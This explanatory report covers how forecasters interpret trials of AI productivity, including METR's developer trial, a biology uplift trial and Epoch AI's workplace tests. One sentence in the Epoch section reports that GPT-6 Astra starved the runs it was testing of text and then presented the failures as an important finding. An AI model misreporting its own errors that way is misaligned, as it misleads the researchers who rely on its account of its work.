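A stricter significance threshold prevents some false positives, but it requires more participants, and recruiting them can take months, during which the model becomes outdated. The guidelines put more weight on an effect's size and confidence interval than on whether it passes a threshold. By that standard, a small trial of a current model is worth publishing quickly even if it is inconclusive, because its results can be combined with those of later trials that use the same tasks.

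## How forecasters weigh and adjust trial results

Forecasters who use a trial of AI at work have to decide how much weight to give an old result. They can't rely on intuition about what the result should have been, because in two trials, experts who knew the design in detail recorded predictions that were far too optimistic about AI.

### Predictions of METR's first trial

Becker and colleagues asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict the result of METR's early-2025 trial with open-source developers. The economists were mostly academics and doctoral students, and the machine-learning experts worked at leading AI companies and universities. All received a detailed description of the trial and its repositories, and knew what share of the developers had used AI tools before.

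The economists predicted that AI would cut completion time by 39%, and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%. In the trial, AI increased completion time by 19%. A 39% cut would mean working 1.64 times as fast with AI as without it, almost twice the measured ratio of 0.84.

The experts had some reason to think carefully. About two thirds could earn up to $50 for an accurate prediction, and the rest up to $100:

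payment = $50 × (1 − (true ratio − predicted ratio)²), but never less than zero

Someone who predicted 1.64 would have earned about $18. Any prediction off by more than 1 earned nothing, so the formula did not always reward an expert's honest best guess, as Becker and colleagues acknowledge.

The experts predicted speed ratios, and the researchers converted these into percentages of time saved, which can exaggerate the saving an expert expected. For example, an expert who thinks ratios of 1 and 3 are equally likely expects an average ratio of 2, which converts to a 50% saving. But a ratio of 1 saves no time and a ratio of 3 saves 67%, so the average saving is 33%. The experts may therefore have expected a time saving somewhat smaller than 39%, though they would hardly have expected a slowdown.

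The developers themselves were good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.59 for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with AI, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. But they misjudged how AI affected those times, and ordinary experience does little to correct this mistake because nobody does the same task both with and without AI.

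### Predictions of the biology trial

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, collected more detailed forecasts of Active Site's laboratory trial with 153 novices. Before the results were known, it asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

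| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median biosecurity expert's predictions fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The superforecasters came closest to both success rates, but they still expected AI to double the novices' success. Although the virologists greatly overestimated how often the novices would succeed, their medians imply that AI would raise success by only a third. Someone who wanted to know how much AI helps, rather than how hard the laboratory work is, might reasonably prefer the virologists' forecast.

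The groups were small, and none of the differences Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant. When they repeatedly resampled their data, superforecasters had the lowest medians and virologists the highest in more than 75% of the samples. This result, from a single trial, modestly supports the idea that forecasting skill helps more than knowledge of the field.

Respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was 0.3%, with the middle half running from 0.005% to 1%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, this time knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

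The 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately started with a lower median forecast, 0.18%, which fell to 0.10%. Eight of them did not change their forecast.

Such small revisions can be reasonable even after a large surprise. Novices' laboratory skill is only one of many things that affect the risk of an outbreak, and forecasters lowered their estimates of that skill by much more than their estimates of the risk. Forecasts also moved closer together in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the result, so some of that agreement may be conformity.

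Most forecasters also cut their predictions for later versions of the trial. The median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial with newer models in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ranged from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77 novices.

This range is surprisingly narrow given how little the first trial established. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 13%, so the forecast for 2030 falls within the range of plausible rates for 2025. The forecasters seem to have expected too much at first and then treated 5.2% as a precise starting point. Repeating the trial once at the same size would do little to test their new forecasts, because a true rate of 7% could produce anywhere from one to ten successes.

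### Projecting an old result forward

A forecaster can allow for a trial's age by widening the uncertainty around its result as time passes, projecting the result along a trend in AI capability, treating the result as a bound, or deciding before the trial ends what each possible result would mean. Widening and projecting work best together, and METR's first trial can serve as an example.

The calculation uses the logarithm of the speed ratio, as chaining does. The 19% slowdown gives a log speed ratio of −log 1.19 = −0.174. The confidence interval of 2% to 39% gives the standard error:

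(log 1.39 − log 1.02) ÷ (2 × 1.96) = 0.079

The next step is to assume a rate of drift, the change in the speed ratio as tools and habits change. Suppose the log speed ratio rises by 0.3 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.3. No trial has measured this rate. A rise of 0.3 would make the same developers 1.35 times as fast each year, relative to working without AI, and one standard deviation either way gives a range from no improvement to about 1.8 times as fast. Time horizons now grow about tenfold a year, so this assumption implies that a tenfold longer horizon adds only about a third to these developers' speed.

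After t years:

central log speed ratio = −0.174 + 0.3 × t

standard deviation = √(0.079² + (0.3 × t)²)

After 18 months (t = 1.5), the central value is 0.276 and the standard deviation is 0.457. Converting back from logarithms gives a central speed ratio of 1.32, with a 95% range of about 0.54 to 3.2.

| Time since the trial | Central speed ratio | 95% range | 95% range if the trial had no sampling error |
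|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 | 0.84 exactly |
| 6 months | 0.98 | 0.70 to 1.36 | 0.73 to 1.31 |
| 12 months | 1.13 | 0.62 to 2.1 | 0.63 to 2.0 |
| 18 months | 1.32 | 0.54 to 3.2 | 0.55 to 3.2 |

Under this assumption, uncertainty about drift exceeds the trial's sampling error after about three months. By 18 months it accounts for 97% of the variance, so even a trial with no sampling error would barely narrow the forecast range. Even if METR had recruited a thousand developers in early 2025, the larger sample would have done little to improve a forecast for late 2026.

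The central value depends almost entirely on the assumed drift. After 18 months, the ratio would be 0.98 with a yearly gain of 0.1 and 2.4 with a yearly gain of 0.7. A forecaster who widened the uncertainty without projecting a trend would keep the central ratio at 0.84 and treat better and worse AI as equally likely, which makes little sense when models have been improving for years.

METR's second experiment is a rough check on the assumption. For a point about eight months after the first trial, the calculation gives a ratio of 1.03, with a range of 0.67 to 1.56. The experiment found ratios of 1.04 for new recruits and 1.22 for returning developers. Both fall within the range, but almost any plausible result would have, and selection effects had probably lowered both figures.

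The calculation also treats drift as an unknown rate that stays the same from year to year. If good and bad years partly cancelled out, the uncertainty would grow more slowly, and the range after 18 months would be about 0.63 to 2.8. The symmetrical distribution gives a 16% chance that AI tools become less useful, which many people would consider too high.

The same method shows how much weight to give a newer trial. Suppose a small trial today found a speed ratio of 1.5, with a standard error of 0.2 on the logarithmic scale, 2.5 times METR's. If the tasks and developers were similar to METR's, such a trial would need about a sixth as much data, or around 40 tasks. Weighting each result by the inverse of its variance would give the new trial 84% of the weight and METR's projected result 16%. The combined ratio would be 1.47, with a range of 1.03 to 2.1.

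### Results as lower or upper bounds

Sometimes a forecaster knows which way a result is wrong but not by how much, and can then use the result as a bound. For example, METR believes that its second experiment understates the gain from AI, which would make the measured gain a lower bound.

The projection above gives a 27% chance that AI still slows the developers down after 18 months. Suppose other evidence convinces a forecaster that a slowdown is no longer possible. Removing the part of the distribution below 1 raises the median ratio from 1.32 to 1.55 and changes the 95% range to about 1.02 to 3.4, though the upper end barely moves.

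A lower bound on time savings should also hold more often than an upper bound as models improve. If AI saved a group of developers at least 10% of their time last year, a better model will usually save them at least that much. METR's transcript analysis gave a soft upper limit on the time its staff saved with the agents of January 2026, but a model released in June could save them more. A lower bound can still fail, for example if the control group's own software improves.

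Safety evaluators mostly need upper bounds on how much AI could help. Active Site's trial showed that a very large benefit from mid-2025 models was unlikely, but it set no upper bound on the benefit from 2026 models.

### Deciding in advance what a result would mean

Active Site asked for the forecasting study partly so that forecasters could record, before they knew the real result, how each possible result would change their views. People who do this can't choose a convenient interpretation later.

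Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to imagine the trial repeated in 2026 with newer models but the same design and number of participants. If 25% of novices with AI and 5% without it completed the core tasks, the median forecast risk of a large outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. The forecasters saw the trial as relevant but far from decisive, since a fivefold benefit in the laboratory would roughly double their forecast risk.

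The rules of probability require today's forecast to equal the average of the forecasts the forecaster would make after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that AI will double programmers' speed by the end of 2027, and expects a new trial before then.

| Speed ratio in the new trial | Chance of this result | Forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|
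| Above 1.5 | 30% | 70% |
| 1.0 to 1.5 | 50% | 30% |
| Below 1.0 | 20% | 20% |

The weighted average is 0.3 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% + 0.2 × 20% = 40%, so these forecasts are consistent. Now suppose the same person would raise the forecast to 70% after a ratio above 1.5 but keep it at 40% after anything lower, because a weak result only describes an old model. The average is then 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 40% = 49%. That person should either forecast 49% already or be willing to go below 40% after a disappointing trial.

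### How people used METR's results

Becker and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that the slowdown they had measured didn't rule out future models speeding up developers in the same setting, and that a significant speedup might come soon if progress continued. But they also took the slowdown as some evidence that AI is less capable in ordinary work than benchmark scores suggest.

Readers disagreed about how long the result would remain useful. One developer who had taken part in the study found the newest models far more capable than those from February, and thought it would be a mistake to still cite the slowdown three months later. Another reader replied that this was one of the worst studies to look for reasons to dismiss, because it showed that people's own impressions of AI were wrong.

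The argument resumed in November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. The model's most intensive users at the company reported a median productivity gain of 2-fold and a mean above 3-fold. A pseudonymous member of the online forum LessWrong, wunan, pointed to these figures and to a comment on them by Hjalmar Wijk, who had given METR feedback on its first trial. Wijk suspected that the self-reports were inflated, but thought that if they were accurate, even the most aggressive scenarios for AI progress had been too cautious. Wijk also thought Anthropic had offered very little evidence against a dramatic acceleration of AI research.

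One forum member did not believe the figures and would have been surprised by a true gain above 50%, because METR's developers had overestimated how much AI helped them. Another member defended Anthropic's staff, arguing that most developers in the trial had used Cursor for less than 50 hours and that top programmers had probably become better judges of their own speed since agents appeared. The sceptic answered that these points weaken the conclusion that AI doesn't help programmers, but not the conclusion that people overestimate its help. Anthropic's staff also had a motive to think well of their own product. The sceptic put the chance that AI had at least doubled the company's coding speed at about 20%.

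METR's developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, a speed ratio of 1.25, but the measured ratio was 0.84, which is 0.67 of what they believed (0.84 ÷ 1.25). If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same proportion, their 2-fold gain would really be 1.34-fold, well within the sceptic's limit, and a 3-fold gain would be about 2-fold. The correction is crude, because nobody has shown that the proportion is the same for experienced users of agents. But it uses the trial's finding about how well people judge AI's help, which probably goes out of date more slowly than its finding about how much AI helps. A better model immediately changes how much AI helps, whereas people's ability to judge that help may improve only with feedback they rarely get.

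In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the small sample, the wording of the questions and the finding from its own first trial that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. METR did not conclude that AI was having little effect, and it criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility of a substantial acceleration in AI research.

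Other estimates don't use trials. Thomas Kwa of METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's researchers from the amount of code the company reported producing in the second quarter of 2026. Such an estimate depends on how coding combines with other work. If planning and interpretation take as much time as coding for every piece of code, even instantaneous coding could at most double the output of code. A larger increase would mean that researchers had changed how they work, or that much of the extra code was of little use.

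Kwa's estimate is more current than any trial, but it has no comparison group, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with its assumptions and conclusion.

### "The next model will fix it"

Anyone can dismiss a disappointing trial by saying that the next model will do better. This reply always sounds reasonable because the next model usually is better, so someone who never counts failed predictions against their forecast can keep it for years.

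The reply has often been right about what models can do alone. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid freelance projects, measures how often human judges consider an AI agent's work at least as good as a professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out. Claude Opus 4.6 later scored 4.2%, Opus 4.8 8.3% and Fable 5 15.8%. In November 2026, about a year after the benchmark came out, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, so 2.5% was far from a lasting limit.

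Only part of that increase came from better models. The Center for AI Safety also gave the newer models better software to work with, and Epoch AI judged in *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* that the first round of tests had probably understated what the earlier models could do. Part of the improvement was therefore possible with the earlier models.

The reply has been less reliable about what people get done. Hua's study of developers on GitHub, for example, found only a small and uncertain rise in merged pull requests after five model upgrades in 2026. A forecaster who expects the next model to help should therefore say which outcome will change, by how much and by when. Fable 5.2 could complete more freelance projects than Fable 5, for instance, without companies that have it releasing software any faster.

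### Old gains and old slowdowns

People who want to believe in rapid progress may set aside METR's 19% slowdown because it is old, yet still cite the 56% time saving that Peng and colleagues found with GitHub Copilot in 2022, even though that result is almost three years older.

Forecasters have some reason to treat old speedups and old slowdowns differently. If AI in 2022 could more than halve the time it took to write a small web server, better AI can presumably do the same, so the old gain is a lower bound for that task. An old slowdown doesn't limit what a newer model can do. But a trial can have other flaws whether it finds a speedup or a slowdown, and writing a small web server is a toy task.

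Forecasters can test for favouritism by applying the same drift to both trials. Peng and colleagues' Copilot trial had a speed ratio of 2.26, which has a logarithm of 0.815. Adding 0.3 a year for the four and a quarter years to late summer 2026 gives 2.09, a speed ratio of about 8. The range from drift alone would be 0.7 to 98. A forecaster who finds this absurd should also doubt METR's adjusted ratio, because the same assumption raised it from 0.84 to 1.32. Perhaps gains level off once checking and waiting take up most of the time, or people's pace is harder to improve on ordinary work than on a short exercise. Either would be a reason to use a smaller drift for both trials.

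### Benchmarks and Epoch AI's own work

A forecaster who discounts an old trial usually relies more on benchmarks, which are up to date but have their own faults. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on the research group Epoch AI's latest reviews of benchmarks made by others. Epoch AI verified one benchmark, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge another four.

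In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give several reasons why high benchmark scores may not carry over to real jobs. Designers often choose questions to separate new models from older ones, not to compare models with people. They favour tasks that are easy to grade, and AI companies sometimes train their models for particular tests. Epoch AI adds that even benchmarks of economically valuable work consist of fairly self-contained tasks, so a high score would mean people can delegate more, not that AI can do the whole job. Forecasters who project a trial's result along a benchmark trend bring these errors into their forecasts.

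Testing current models on an organization's real work avoids some of these problems and gives a more recent result. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, Anson Ho argued for choosing tasks that people do regularly and repeatedly testing AI on them. AI agents at the time failed all the tasks he tried from his own job, but he predicted that this would change by the end of the decade.

Hong, Burnham and Bye then expanded the test to 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. They gave six leading models about as much background as a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help. Reviewers judged the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague's work.

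Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Even so, if an employee had submitted the work, it would have needed revision or been rejected on every task. Models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

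In November 2026, Hong repeated the exercise with six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were both released that month. Those two had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. None of the six met the standard for an employee. No better model was available to the public, so the gap between benchmark scores and work that an employer would accept can persist even when the models tested are current and publication isn't delayed.

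Eleven tasks at one small research organization are a narrow basis for a forecast, and a single attempt without feedback is a harsh test because an employee would normally ask questions and revise a first draft. The average score can also understate progress. Hong, Burnham and Bye removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. With equal weighting and a score of 100% on that task, the average would have been about 68% instead of 65%. Removing every task that AI masters keeps the test difficult, but the average would stay low even if AI took over most of the organization's work.

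The test measures what models do alone, so it can't show how much faster people work when they use them. Suppose a research report takes an employee ten hours, and checking an AI draft that meets 65% of the requirements takes two. If the draft lacks only a few captions and sources, repairs might take another three hours, and AI has halved the time. If the draft is based on a badly designed experiment that the employee has to run again, repairs might take nine hours, making the total longer than it would have been without AI. Epoch AI would have to time its staff correcting the drafts to learn which case is more common.
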